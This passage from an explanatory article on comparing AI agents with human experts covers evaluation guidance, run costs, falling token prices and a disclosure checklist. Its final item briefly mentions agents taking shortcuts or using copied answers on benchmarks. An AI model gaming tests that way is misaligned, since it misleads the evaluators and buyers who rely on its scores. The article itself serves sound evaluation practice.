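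Official guidance so far mainly covers the AI side of the comparison. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a draft on automated benchmarks for public comment. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the draft. The guidance advises evaluators to run several trials per question and to report the reasoning-effort setting, the company serving the model and the uncertainty in the results. For comparisons between AI and people, it recommends a statistically robust human baseline.

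These recommendations would improve the evidence for many human-AI comparisons, but they don't determine what to hold equal. The guidance's cost-control principle concerns the evaluator's spending on tests, not the price of the AI's work relative to a person's. The guidance doesn't cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, although the Network notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. An evaluator could follow all of it and still leave out wages, failed human attempts and the time spent reviewing the AI's work.

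### Expense and changing prices

The main practical objection to fuller reporting is its cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an independent reproduction with 242 agent runs cost $46,000, or about $190 per run, where a run covers every task in a benchmark. The most expensive runs cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Three repeats at each of four budgets would require twelve runs per model.

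Several measures reduce the expense. One long run can supply a whole score curve, though it has the planning problem described above. The Network advises starting with a small trial to catch faults before paying for a full one. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, but it still considers their reliability an open question. The forecasts may be least reliable for tasks that an agent solves only near the end of a large budget.

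The claim also determines how much testing is necessary. A buyer who would never spend more than $50 per task needs the curve only up to $50. Someone who wants to show that a model can't carry out a cyberattack needs to test with a much larger budget, because an attacker might be willing to spend that much.

For skilled work, human runs can cost more than AI runs. In TasteVal, six runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on one task cost about $1,700 at its average price, while three expert runs cost about $27,400. Evaluators can reuse the expert results for later models if the tasks stay secret and the rules don't change. Publishing the human results in detail spreads their cost over many comparisons.

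A dollar comparison can also become wrong within months because prices change. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release. Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that papers publish input and output token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. The counts should also separate cached input, because the caching discount cut the token bill by about two-thirds in the earlier programming example. Reporting human hours separately from wages lets readers update the labor cost in the same way.

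When tokens get cheaper, recalculating the cost of an old run doesn't always show what the same budget can now achieve. If token prices drop to a fifth, $100 buys as much work as $500 did before, and the agent may reach a better result. A reader can estimate that result only if the evaluator published a score curve extending to $500. AISI notes that abilities too expensive to use today may become affordable as prices fall. A high cost is therefore only a temporary reason to discount a dangerous ability.

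### What a comparison should disclose

- The claim, and what the evaluator held equal. Otherwise, readers may take a win in the same number of hours for a saving of money.
- Each side's budget, what it actually spent and what limit it expected. An agent that used $1,200 of a $3,000 budget hasn't shown what it can do with $3,000.
- Scores at several budgets, or at least whether each side was still improving when it stopped. This helps readers distinguish a spending limit from a limit of ability.
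- The number of copies running and the compute available for experiments, so that nobody mistakes extra hardware for better judgement.
- Input, cached and output tokens, with the prices and their date. Without these, readers can't correct the cost when prices change.
- Every attempt, including failures, and how someone picked out the successes. Reporting only the cheapest success can understate a buyer's cost more than tenfold.
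- Time spent on review, repairs and set-up. If the evaluator leaves it out, the price of the tokens looks like the price of a finished job.
- The participants' experience, hours, pay and tools, and which of their attempts counted. These details reveal a weak human baseline, or a comparison between the best human attempt and an average AI run.
- The variation between repeated runs, and any check of the logs for shortcuts. The variation guards against ranking systems by luck, and the check keeps copied answers from counting as ability.
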